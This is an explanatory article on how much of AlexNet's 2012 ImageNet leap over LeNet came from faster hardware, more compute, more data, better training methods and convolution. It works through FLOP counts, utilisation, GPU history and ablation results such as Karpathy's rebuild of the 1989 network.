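# How much of the AlexNet leap came from algorithms, hardware and convolution, and how the shares are estimated

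## What was the AlexNet leap, and what could have caused it?

AlexNet is an artificial neural network for recognising objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports that their winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among the network's five best guesses. The runner-up's error was 26.2%. Over the next year or two, most computer vision researchers switched to neural networks.

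AlexNet's design was old: from 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories had trained similar networks, the LeNets, to read handwritten digits. Between LeNet and AlexNet, computers became far faster, labelled images became plentiful and researchers found better ways to train networks. Knowing how much each change contributed helps in predicting further progress, because chips, data and ideas improve at different rates and for different reasons.

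### How a network learns from labelled images

A network takes the pixel values of an image and passes them through a series of layers, each made of many units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number (a weight), adds the products and one more adjustable number (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple curve called the non-linearity. Without that curve, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. The last layer has one output for each possible label. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

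Training sets the parameters. They start at random values, and a labelled image goes through the network. A formula then gives the loss, L, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the right label. The next step, backpropagation, computes for every weight w how much the loss would change if w changed slightly. It begins at the last layer and moves towards the first, reusing at each layer the results from the one after it; Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces the formula to the chain rule of school calculus. Every weight then takes a small step that lowers the loss:

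w ← w − ε · ∂L/∂w

Here ε, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The procedure repeats for each training image or small batch of images (AlexNet used batches of 128), and a training run goes through the whole training set many times. Researchers judge the network by its error on test images not used in training.

In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional layer instead applies the same small filter at every position of the image. Its two restrictions are locality, meaning each unit is connected only to a small patch of the image, and weight sharing, meaning the units at all positions use the same weights.

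The first layer of LeNet-5, the best-known LeNet, shows the effects of locality and weight sharing. It has six filters of 5 by 5 pixels (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*). On an input of 32 by 32 pixels, each filter fits at 28 × 28 = 784 positions, so the layer has 6 × 784 = 4,704 units. If each unit had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need about 4.8 million weights. Locality reduces the arithmetic by cutting the number of connections to 122,304. Weight sharing keeps those connections but leaves the network only 156 parameters to learn from data, 25 weights and a bias for each filter.

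### LeNet and AlexNet

The 1989 network in the table below is one of the LeNet family. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) described it in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, having cut it down from a network with about four times as many parameters. They trained it on digits that the US Postal Service had collected from envelopes in Buffalo, plus some printed ones. LeNet-5 followed nine years later and went into commercial machines that read millions of bank cheques.

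| | LeNet (1989) | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 10 digits | 10 digits | 1,000 object categories |
| Image size in pixels | 16 × 16, grey | 32 × 32, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
| Training images | 9,840 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Passes through them | 30 | 20 | about 90 |
| Layers | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Parameters | 2,578 | 60,000 | 60 million |

The layers of LeNet-5 and AlexNet are counted differently. LeNet-5's seven layers include two subsampling layers, which average neighbouring outputs so that the exact position of a feature matters less. AlexNet's eight leave out its three pooling layers, which do a similar job by taking the largest of the neighbouring outputs. AlexNet has eleven layers if these are included.

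There is a similar discrepancy in LeNet-5's connection count, which bears on how much arithmetic the network needed. LeCun and colleagues reported 345,308 connections in total. But their third layer applies 1,516 parameters at 100 positions, which makes 151,600 connections, not the 156,000 in their text, so the true total is nearer 341,000.

Apart from scale, the two networks are very similar. Each begins with convolutional layers, some followed by subsampling or pooling, and ends with fully connected layers that hold nearly all the parameters. In LeNet-5, the convolutional and subsampling layers before the fully connected ones account for only 1,716 of the 60,000 parameters. In AlexNet, the filter sizes imply about 2.3 million parameters in the five convolutional layers, or roughly 4% of the total.

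The two networks were trained on very different machines. The 1989 network trained for three days on a Sun SPARCstation 1, an office workstation. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed for video games and carry out many simple calculations at once.

### The contest

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge began in 2010 and is described in a 2014 paper of the same name by its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues. They took 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs that paid workers had labelled online. The first contest had 1,461,406 images. The PASCAL VOC contest, on which it was modelled, had 19,737 images in 20 categories that year. Entrants trained their programs on the public images and submitted predictions for test images whose labels the organisers withheld.

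Winners' scores from different years are not exactly comparable, because the organisers replaced 321 of the categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. The 2010 test images, whose labels the organisers later released, allow a cleaner comparison. The 2010 winner had a top-5 error of 28.2% on those images. Refined versions of the same general approach later brought the best published error down to 25.7%, an improvement of 2.5 percentage points. A single AlexNet reached 17.0%, a further improvement of 8.7 points.

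The 2012 results show the same pattern. Geoffrey Hinton's slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* (2015) list four rival groups, from Tokyo, Oxford, Amsterdam and a French partnership between the institute INRIA and Xerox. Their errors were between 26.1% and 29.5%, so strong teams had converged on about the same level. Their systems worked in stages, and experts had designed much of the early processing by hand. The runner-up, for example, averaged several classifiers that used Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of small patches of the image, whereas AlexNet learned its features from the pixels.

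### The candidate causes

One candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a network, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Twice as many passes through the same images take twice the training compute, whatever the chip. Hardware speed is something else: the number of operations per second that a chip can perform (FLOP/s). The signal-processing chip on which Le Cun and colleagues ran their finished network in 1989 had a peak of 12.5 million multiply-and-add steps per second, or 25 million FLOP/s. The two quantities are related as follows:

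training compute = hardware speed × utilisation × number of chips × training time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. A team can raise its training compute with faster chips, but also with more chips or a longer run, which a bigger budget can pay for. An estimate of compute's contribution therefore doesn't isolate the contribution of hardware.

Labelled data is the second candidate. AlexNet had 20 times as many training images as LeNet-5 and about 120 times as many as the 1989 network. In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues called the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

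Better training methods are another possible cause. Many of them raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that they reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. AlexNet used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative sums and leave positive sums unchanged, where LeNet had used an S-shaped curve. In a test on a small four-layer network, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that ReLUs reached a 25% training error in a sixth of the iterations needed with an S-shaped curve. Other methods improved the result but required more compute. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, roughly doubled the number of iterations AlexNet needed, but without it the network fitted its training images too closely and did worse on new ones. Measuring efficiency at one fixed level of performance can miss the value of such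 methods.

Convolution is the last candidate, and it works through inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learner that make it favour some solutions before it sees data. One assumption built into a convolutional layer is that a filter that finds edges in one corner of a picture will also be useful in the other corners. Le Cun and colleagues adopted the design for this reason in 1989, arguing that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have "far too many parameters to be able to generalize correctly".

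### Hinton's informal accounting

In a 2015 slide, Hinton listed four things that were wrong with backpropagation in 1986: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers initialised the weights badly, and they used the wrong type of non-linearity. He gave numbers only for the first two, so the list can't be used to divide the credit between data and computing on one side and methods on the other.

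The numbers are also only a lecturer's order-of-magnitude estimates, and they vary. In slides for their 2012 online course, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues put the computers at thousands of times too slow and the datasets at hundreds of times too small. Those figures are for the 1990s, when computers were already faster than in 1986, which may explain some of the thousandfold difference but probably not all of it. Hinton also explains in the course why initialisation belongs on the list. In the transcript of the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he says that the gradients, the derivatives used to decide which way to move each weight, tended to die out on their way back through a deep network with badly chosen starting weights.

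Hinton was using the list to explain why networks with many layers disappointed in general, and both sets of slides name convolutional networks as an exception. The list is therefore a poor explanation of why AlexNet succeeded where LeNet had not, though people often use it that way. Its ratio for data is also wrong for LeNet. AlexNet had 20 or 120 times as much data, depending on the version of LeNet, rather than thousands of times as much.

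In 1998, LeCun and colleagues credited progress in handwriting recognition to cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases and more powerful learning techniques. The 2012 leap in recognizing photographs is usually explained by the same three factors. Because this explanation fits both cases equally well, it can't account for why the second leap was so much larger unless someone quantifies each factor.

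### Three spans and a puzzle

Estimates of those quantities cover three different spans of time, and writers often quote a figure for one as if it belonged to another.

| Span | Years | Comparison | What both sides had |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet to AlexNet | 1989 or 1998 to 2012 | An early and a late convolutional network | Convolution and backpropagation |
| The contest jump | 2011 to 2012 | AlexNet and the best hand-engineered systems | The contest's labelled images |
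| After AlexNet | 2012 onward | Later networks and AlexNet | The ImageNet task |

LeNet and AlexNet have no common measure of performance. LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of its test digits and AlexNet's entry missed 15.3% of its photographs, but the second task is so much harder that the two rates can't be meaningfully compared. Their inputs (operations, images and parameters) can be. The other two spans do share a measure, top-5 error. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. (The 16.4% is the score of five averaged AlexNets; the 15.3% entry added two more networks that had trained on extra ImageNet pictures.) The widely quoted 44-fold gain in training efficiency also came after AlexNet, so it isn't evidence about what separated AlexNet from LeNet.

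The possible causes of the leap depend on which two systems are compared. Everyone in the contest had almost the same labelled images, so a shortage of data cannot explain why the runner-up did worse than AlexNet, though AlexNet may have made better use of the images. Convolution could explain some of that gap, since the runner-up's system was not a convolutional network. Between LeNet and AlexNet, the amount of data grew enormously, so data is a possible cause. Convolution cannot by itself explain why AlexNet did what LeNet could not, because LeNet already used it.

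Convolution could still have mattered more in 2012 than in 1998 if its advantage grows with the size of the problem. The digit results are consistent with this, since convolution had no lead over the best alternative at that smaller scale. LeNet-5, with artificially distorted images added to its training set, had an error of 0.8%, the same as a support vector machine, which uses no convolution. In 2012, a convolutional network won by almost 11 percentage points.

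Krizhevsky and colleagues, who built AlexNet and wrote its GPU code, said that convolutional networks had been "prohibitively expensive to apply in large scale to high-resolution images" until GPUs became powerful enough. On this view, convolution was necessary and had been available since 1989, but the field lacked the computing power to use it at scale. Krizhevsky and colleagues did not quantify how much more computation AlexNet took.

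## How much more computing did AlexNet use than LeNet, and how much of that was faster hardware?

AlexNet's training took about 190,000 times as many arithmetic operations as LeNet-5's. Faster chips account for a factor of about 4,000. The rest came from using more of each chip's capacity, running two chips instead of one, and training for longer. Readers can check these figures using the details both teams published about their networks and machines.

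### Counting the operations

Each connection takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so with about 341,000 connections LeNet-5 needs about 682,000 operations to pass one image forward through the network. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because for each connection it computes one derivative for the weight and another for the layer below. Training on an image therefore costs three times as much as recognising it. With 60,000 images and 20 passes, the total is:

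341,000 × 2 × 3 × 60,000 × 20 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP

This total could be slightly too low or too high. LeCun and colleagues reported that a rival classifier needed 650,000 multiply-and-add steps per digit, about 60% more than LeNet-5 needed. That implies roughly 400,000 steps for LeNet-5 instead of 341,000, and a total of 2.9 × 10¹². But the factor of three is a little too high, because training needs no derivatives for the pixels, and the first layer, which reads the pixels, has over a third of the connections. A program that skips those derivatives needs only about 2.2 × 10¹² operations.

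OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of the computing behind well-known AI systems, applies the same formula to AlexNet and gets 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Its inputs are 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, 1.2 million images and 90 passes. With these inputs, the formula gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷, and the difference is probably due to rounding in the 0.75. The layer sizes in the 2012 paper imply 0.724 billion steps, which does give 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The five convolutional layers do about 92% of this arithmetic with 4% of the parameters, because the network applies each filter at hundreds or thousands of positions.

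Training AlexNet took about 190,000 times as much arithmetic as training LeNet-5, or 160,000 to 210,000 times with the alternative counts for LeNet-5. Most of the increase came from the larger network and images, which required about 2,100 times as much arithmetic per image. AlexNet also trained on 20 times as many images and went through them 4.5 times as often. These figures are for a single AlexNet. The average of five networks that scored 16.4% in the contest took five times as much.

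The ratio also depends on which LeNet you start from. The 1989 network needed about 100,000 multiply-and-add steps per image, so 30 passes through its 9,840 images come to about 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. AlexNet used over 2.6 million times as much.

The 1989 figure also provides a check on the method. The 1989 team trained its network for three days on a Sun workstation. At that speed, LeNet-5 would have taken about six weeks to train. This is consistent with LeCun and colleagues' 1998 statement that a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed "several weeks' training" in 1989.

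### Splitting the ratio

Training compute is the product of hardware speed, utilisation, number of chips and training time, so the ratio of 190,000 can be split into these four factors. LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 for two to three days on one 200 MHz R10000 processor in a Silicon Graphics server. MIPS Technologies' 1994 product overview, *R10000 Microprocessor*, lists two floating-point instructions per clock cycle, which gives a peak of 0.4 billion operations per second (0.4 GFLOP/s) at 200 MHz. *ORIGIN 2000*, an entry in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, supports this with a peak of 24.96 GFLOP/s for 64 of these processors at 195 MHz, or 0.39 each.

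AlexNet's graphics cards were far faster. The specification sheet *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011) gives a peak of 1,581 GFLOP/s for one card.

| | LeNet-5 | AlexNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one chip | 0.4 GFLOP/s | 1,581 GFLOP/s | 3,950 |
| Number of chips | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Training time (midpoint) | 2.5 days | 5.5 days | 2.2 |
| Utilisation | 2.8% | 31% | 11 |
| Training compute | 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 190,000 |

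Neither team reported its utilisation, so the table's figures are the counted operations divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. The four ratios must therefore multiply to 190,000 whether or not each one is right. An error in the training time, for example, causes an error in the utilisation. LeNet-5's reported training time of two to three days gives a utilisation of 2.4% to 3.6%, and AlexNet's five to six days gives 29% to 34%.

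OpenAI also estimated AlexNet's compute from its training time, which gives some outside support for the direct count. It assumed 33% utilisation, based on its own researchers' experience with GPUs, and got a similar figure, 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The same method fails for LeNet-5, because OpenAI's usual assumption of 17% utilisation for ordinary processors would make the compute estimate six times too high. For systems before 2012, OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

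Because the four ratios multiply, we can compare their contributions on a logarithmic scale. The total increase, a factor of 190,000, is about 5.3 powers of ten. Faster chips contribute 3.6 of these, better utilisation 1.0, and the second chip and the longer run about 0.3 each. By this measure, faster chips account for about two-thirds of the increase and better utilisation for a fifth.

Training time stayed between two and six days over 23 years. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the time they were willing to wait and the memory on their GPUs limited the size of their network. A GTX 580 had only 3 GB, too little for AlexNet, so they put half of the network on each of two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers.

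Training AlexNet on LeNet-5's processor would have taken about 1,300 years at LeNet-5's utilisation and about 120 years at 31% utilisation, so researchers in 1998 could not have trained it just by running their hardware for longer.

### Why utilisation is partly a software achievement

During LeNet-5's training, the R10000 took about 18 clock cycles per operation, although it could in principle do two operations per cycle. The hardware could run much closer to its peak speed, since the 64-processor machine in TOP500's ranking reached 83% of its peak on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations.

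Linpack is easy to run efficiently because it consists of large, regular blocks of arithmetic, so a processor can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. LeNet-5 was harder because it had small filters and irregular connections in its third layer, and it updated its weights after every image. LeCun and colleagues also wrote their software in their own dialect of Lisp, which they translated into the faster language C. It isn't clear how much each of these contributed to the low utilisation, but none of them is a limit of the chip.

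Good software matters even more on a graphics chip, because most of the chip's speed comes from doing many operations at once. The GTX 580's cores run at 1,544 MHz, 7.7 times the clock rate of the R10000. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* lists 512 cores, and each can do a multiplication and an addition per cycle, so the chip can do 1,024 operations per cycle, compared with two for the R10000. The 3,950-fold gain in peak speed is 7.7 times 512, and a program that did one operation at a time would have missed nearly all of it.

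Convolution suits a parallel chip because a filter's results at different positions don't depend on one another. Training in batches also helps, because the chip can process many images before the weights change. AlexNet's 11-fold gain in utilisation is therefore hard to assign to either hardware or algorithms, since it required a chip that could do parallel arithmetic, a network design and training method that could use it, and a programmer who made them work together.

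### Graphics chips before AlexNet

Researchers had been training networks on graphics chips (GPUs) for several years before 2012, at first with modest gains. In *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2006) ran a two-layer fully connected network over three times as fast on a GPU as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues then did the same for convolutional networks. Their 2006 paper, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, describes how to rearrange the work of a convolutional layer into one multiplication of two large matrices. Very fast routines for multiplying matrices already existed for ordinary processors, and using them made training 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast without new hardware. The GPU version, which used small programs meant for colouring pixels, was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original, so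 it was only about a third faster than the improved program on an ordinary processor.

By 2009 the reported gains were much larger. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, made training about 100 times faster. They used CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its graphics chips.

Krizhevsky (2009), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, reported that his convolution routines ran 125 to 150 times as fast on a GPU as on a 2.4 GHz Intel Core 2 Duo. The network was small, with one convolutional layer and colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, but programming it took a lot of work. His main routine applied 64 filters to 128 images and gave each of the 8,192 filter-image pairs its own group of 256 threads. He tried having each thread handle several filters, but that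 was slower. He made the layer's output 32 positions wide instead of 33 because the chip handled 32 better. One routine loaded most of its data twice because that was the fastest method he found. Two routines with the same number of operations differed in speed by 25%.

The 125-fold figure compares the GPU with his own equivalent program on the Intel chip. His timings imply that the GPU did about 240 billion operations per second and the Intel chip about 2 billion. The Intel chip was therefore doing less than one operation per clock cycle, although each of its two cores could do several. If reorganising the work had made the Intel program three times as fast, as it did for Chellapilla and colleagues, the GPU's advantage would have fallen to about 40-fold.

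Another drawback of many early GPU programs was that they were hard-coded around the constraints of a particular chip. By 2011, researchers had a fast program flexible enough to test many network designs.

These speed-ups cannot be multiplied by the ratios between LeNet-5 and AlexNet, because the ratios already include them. Comparing a GPU with an ordinary processor of the same period measures the benefit of switching from one kind of chip to the other. The 3,950-fold ratio in peak speed includes that switch, along with 16 years of general progress in chipmaking, and the 11-fold ratio in utilisation includes Krizhevsky's programming.

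### Speed, compute and cost

AlexNet's hardware was also cheap. According to TechSpot, the GTX 580 cost $499 when it went on sale in November 2010, so AlexNet's two cards cost about $1,000. An article hosted by EPFL gives a 1996 price of $3,000 for one 195 MHz R10000 processor, about three times as much. Higher spending on chips therefore does not explain the increase in compute between 1998 and 2012.

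These prices imply that peak speed per dollar rose about 24,000-fold, but this figure is rough. The R10000 was expensive partly because it was in short supply, and its price had probably fallen by the time LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5. It was also a processor for workstations and servers, while the GTX 580 was a mass-market product for video gamers. The gain would probably look smaller with a cheap desktop processor as the 1990s baseline. Other adjustments would increase the gain, because the GTX 580's price includes memory and a circuit board, and $3,000 in 1996 was worth more than $3,000 in 2010.

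How much hardware improved between LeNet-5 and AlexNet depends on the measure. Peak chip speed rose 3,950-fold, and peak speed per dollar about 24,000-fold. The speed achieved in training rose 87,000-fold, from about 11 million to about 990 billion operations per second, but that includes the second card and better software. Training compute rose 190,000-fold, but that also includes the longer run, so using it as the measure of hardware improvement overstates the gain in chip speed almost 50-fold.

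### After 2012: more chips and more money

The best-known figure for the years after AlexNet comes from OpenAI (2018), which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The series began with AlexNet and ended with programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go.

OpenAI found that compute doubled only about every two years from 1959 to 2012. At that pace, it would have grown 128-fold in the 14 years between LeNet-5 and AlexNet, rather than 190,000-fold. The pair exaggerates the general trend because LeNet-5 was a small network on a single processor, while AlexNet was among the largest training runs of its time.

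Computing use grew for different reasons after 2012 than it had between LeNet-5 and AlexNet. OpenAI attributed the later growth partly to chips that did more operations per second for a given price, but mainly to researchers who used more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It didn't say how much each contributed, but its worked examples include enough detail to calculate the split for individual systems. The two shown below with the LeNet-5 comparison are Xception, an image-recognition network, and Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design.

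| Increase from one system to the next | Number of chips or cards | Peak speed of each | Training time | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 to AlexNet | 2 | 3,950 | 2.2 | 11 | 190,000 |
| AlexNet to Xception | 30 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 1 (assumed) | 880 |
| AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search | 400 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1 (assumed) | 5,400 |

Nearly all of the hardware gain between LeNet-5 and AlexNet came from faster chips. In the later comparisons, most of it came from using more chips. Neural Architecture Search, for example, used 800 GPUs, each less than three times as fast as one of AlexNet's.

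Hardware costs allow a rough split of the whole 300,000-fold increase. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars. AlexNet's two cards cost about $1,000, so spending on hardware had risen between 1,000-fold and 9,000-fold. That leaves a factor of about 30 to 300 for better price-performance, longer runs and higher utilisation combined. The estimate excludes the computer that housed AlexNet's cards, and including it would lower the growth in spending.

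Another approach is to compare the growth with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. According to OpenAI, a doubling every two years would have produced only a 7-fold increase over the same period. An earlier version of the post, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, assumed a doubling every 18 months and gave 12-fold. That leaves a factor of about 43,000 for everything other than Moore's law, or about 25,000 using the earlier version. But Moore's law doesn't directly describe the price of arithmetic, so neither factor measures spending.

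Using more chips also required better methods. According to OpenAI, most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight GPUs, partly because few researchers had the infrastructure to train on more. Over the next two years, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, but splitting each batch of images among more chips brought diminishing returns. Much larger batches and new kinds of search then raised the number of chips a run could use effectively. As with AlexNet's utilisation, part of the apparent growth in hardware depended on progress in algorithms. The calculations do not count gains in algorithmic efficiency, such as the 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019 reported in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020).

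The 300,000-fold figure depends on which systems are included. OpenAI fitted its trend to only 15 systems, and the ratio depends heavily on the last one. If the series stopped at Neural Architecture Search, it would show growth of about 5,000-fold. OpenAI also claimed that its estimate for each system was accurate only to within a factor of two or three. Later estimates that used the same methods but covered 2012 to 2022 put the doubling time at 5.7 months. At that rate, computing would grow only about 1,900-fold in the roughly five years that a 3.4-month doubling time takes to produce 300,000-fold growth.

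## What do experiments that change one ingredient at a time show?

To find out how well AlexNet would have done with older training methods or fewer images, researchers run ablations, experiments that remove or replace one ingredient of a system and measure the change. Counting operations isn't enough, because it measures only the increase in computing between LeNet-5 and AlexNet. Ablations on AlexNet and related networks show large gains from both training methods and data. But the size of each gain depends on the network, the task and the other ingredients already in place, so neither has a fixed share of the credit.

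### AlexNet's own ablations

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several of AlexNet's ingredients in 2012. The table shows by how many percentage points each one reduced the top-5 and top-1 errors. The top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's best guess was wrong.

| Ingredient | Alternative | Top-1 gain | Top-5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response normalisation | None | 1.4 | 1.2 |
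| Overlapping pooling | Pooling without overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random colour changes during training | None | Over 1 | Not reported |
| Full network on two cards | Half the filters, on one card | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test image | One prediction per image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Any one of the middle layers | The network without it | About 2 | Not reported |

Response normalisation reduces a unit's output when other filters respond strongly at the same position. In overlapping pooling, neighbouring pooling units share some of their inputs. All of these gains are small compared with the 8.7 percentage points by which a single AlexNet beat the best earlier top-5 error on the 2010 images. Batch normalisation later superseded response normalisation, so the version of AlexNet in *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, leaves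 response normalisation out.

The table omits the ingredients that probably mattered most. One is the main form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. AlexNet trained on random crops of each photograph and their mirror images, up to 2,048 versions per photograph. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported only that the network overfitted badly without them, fitting its training images too closely, and that they would have had to use a much smaller network. An ablation can't measure the effect of such an ingredient separately, because removing it also means changing the network.

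The other is dropout, which the Toronto group tested a few months before the contest. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) trained a network much like AlexNet. Its top-1 error on the 2010 contest images was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best hand-engineered system had an error of 45.7%, so the network beat it only with dropout.

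This comparison probably overstates the benefit of dropout. According to the paper's appendix, the network without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, so the 6.2-point gain isn't due to dropout alone. Hinton and colleagues also chose the design that worked best with dropout, and a network designed to work without it might have done better. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, where it cut the error from 16.6% to 15.6%.

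Augmentation would have helped AlexNet's rivals too. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) applied the augmentation used for convolutional networks to older methods such as Fisher vectors, which improved by a similar amount. Three of these researchers had been on the Oxford team that competed against AlexNet in 2012. Part of AlexNet's lead may therefore have come from a technique that didn't require a neural network.

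### Averaging and extra data in the contest result

AlexNet's winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. Two of them were first trained on ImageNet's whole autumn 2011 collection, about 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories. The next table separates the effects of averaging and extra data, using Krizhevsky and colleagues' results and the official scores from ImageNet (2012).

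| System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Five AlexNets, averaged | 16.4% |
| One network with extra training data and an extra layer | 16.6% |
| Seven networks, averaged, two of them with extra data | 15.3% |
| Runner-up (Tokyo), several classifiers combined | 26.2% |
| Oxford's baseline system | 27.3% |

The two single-network errors come from the contest's validation images and the rest from its test images. This makes little difference, because the seven-network average had error rates within 0.1 points of each other on the two sets.

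A single AlexNet had an error rate 8.0 percentage points lower than the runner-up's, which is almost three-quarters of the winning margin of 10.9 points. Averaging five networks added 1.8 points, and including two networks trained with extra data added the last 1.1. The last two shares change if the extra data is counted first. The extra data then lowers a single network's error from 18.2% to 16.6%, a gain of 1.6 points, and averaging accounts for the remaining 1.3.

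The runner-up also benefited from averaging. When both sides average and use only the contest's images, the gap is 9.8 points. The gap between a single AlexNet and Oxford's baseline is 9.1 points. AlexNet would therefore have won easily without averaging or extra images, but the headline gap of almost 11 points is about a tenth larger than the gap it achieved with the contest's images alone.

### A 1989 network with modern training methods

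The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a similar test in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). He rebuilt a digit-reading convolutional network that LeCun's team had described in 1989 and added modern training methods step by step, without making the network bigger. The network had 9,760 parameters, nearly four times as many as the smaller 1989 network described earlier. He trained it on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels and tested it on another 2,007.

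His copy wasn't exact. He believed that the original postal digits no longer existed, so he used shrunken digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection. He also had to guess the starting weights and some of the connections, and he used a simpler training algorithm. The original network made 102 mistakes on its test digits, and his copy made 82 on the MNIST ones.

| Change, added to those above it | Passes | Training mistakes | Test mistakes |
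|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 45 | 82 |
| New loss | 23 | 0 | 87 |
| AdamW | 23 | 0 | 72 |
| Augmentation | 60 | 123 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 106 | 32 |

The 1989 network learned to output numbers close to +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others, and its loss was the squared difference from those targets. Karpathy replaced this loss with cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing among categories, which depends on the probability the network gives to the right one. The network became easier to train and learned its training images perfectly, but it overfit and did slightly worse on new ones.

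AdamW, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, reduced the test mistakes to 72. It also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which discourages overfitting, so the drop may not be due entirely to the better search for weights.

The largest gain came from augmentation. Karpathy shifted the training images by up to one pixel in each direction, and test mistakes fell to 43 even though the network made more mistakes in training. Adding dropout and replacing the S-shaped curve with ReLUs cut test mistakes to 32. He had found that ReLUs alone made little difference to the original network, so he credited most of this gain to dropout.

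Together the changes removed about 60% of the mistakes. They also needed more computing, because augmentation and dropout make learning slower. Training took 80 passes instead of 23, and Karpathy estimated that with the changes the original three-day run would have taken almost 12 days. More passes alone had not helped the original network much. The extra computing was useful only in combination with the new methods, so it makes little sense to assign it a separate share of the gain.

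Karpathy also tried a tiny vision transformer, a network that compares patches of an image with one another instead of relying on convolution. It had about as many parameters and operations as the convolutional network but did worse, perhaps because convolution's built-in assumptions help most when data is scarce.

### The gain from data depends on what came first

Karpathy then went back to the original methods and enlarged the training set about sevenfold, to 50,000 images. This reduced test mistakes from 82 to 54. Adding the modern methods reduced them to 24.

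| | 1989 methods | Modern methods | Gain from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,291 images | 82 | 32 | 50 |
| 50,000 images | 54 | 24 | 30 |
| Gain from data | 28 | 8 | |

The two changes together removed 58 mistakes. Changing the data first removes 28 of them (48%), while changing it after the methods removes only 8 (14%). Both figures are correct measures of the data's contribution. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the data 31%, but this average is a rule for dividing the credit and isn't a separate measurement.

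The gains from data and methods should overlap somewhat. Shifted copies of an image serve as extra training data, and dropout reduces the overfitting that a small training set causes, so both techniques matter less when more real images are available.

Measuring the gains in percentage points may also exaggerate how much the order matters. The extra data removed 34% of the mistakes made with the old methods and 25% of those made with the new ones. Switching to the new methods removed 61% of the mistakes on the small training set and 56% on the large one. Much of the difference between 28 and 8 points arises because the better network had fewer mistakes left to remove.

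The numbers are also noisy. Karpathy reported one result for each step, and a count of about 30 mistakes would typically vary by five or six with a different set of test digits. The rise from 82 to 87 means very little, and the 8-mistake reduction from data could be partly luck, but the drop from 82 to 32 is much too large to be luck. He also added the methods in only one order, so dropout might have removed more than 11 mistakes if he had tried it before augmentation.

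Enlarging the training set also changed both the data and the compute. Karpathy ran the 50,000-image version for 100 passes, so it processed 5 million images in training, compared with about 168,000 in the original run, and used 30 times the training compute. He correctly noted that more data would have improved the 1989 system without slowing it down in use, but training it this way would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation.

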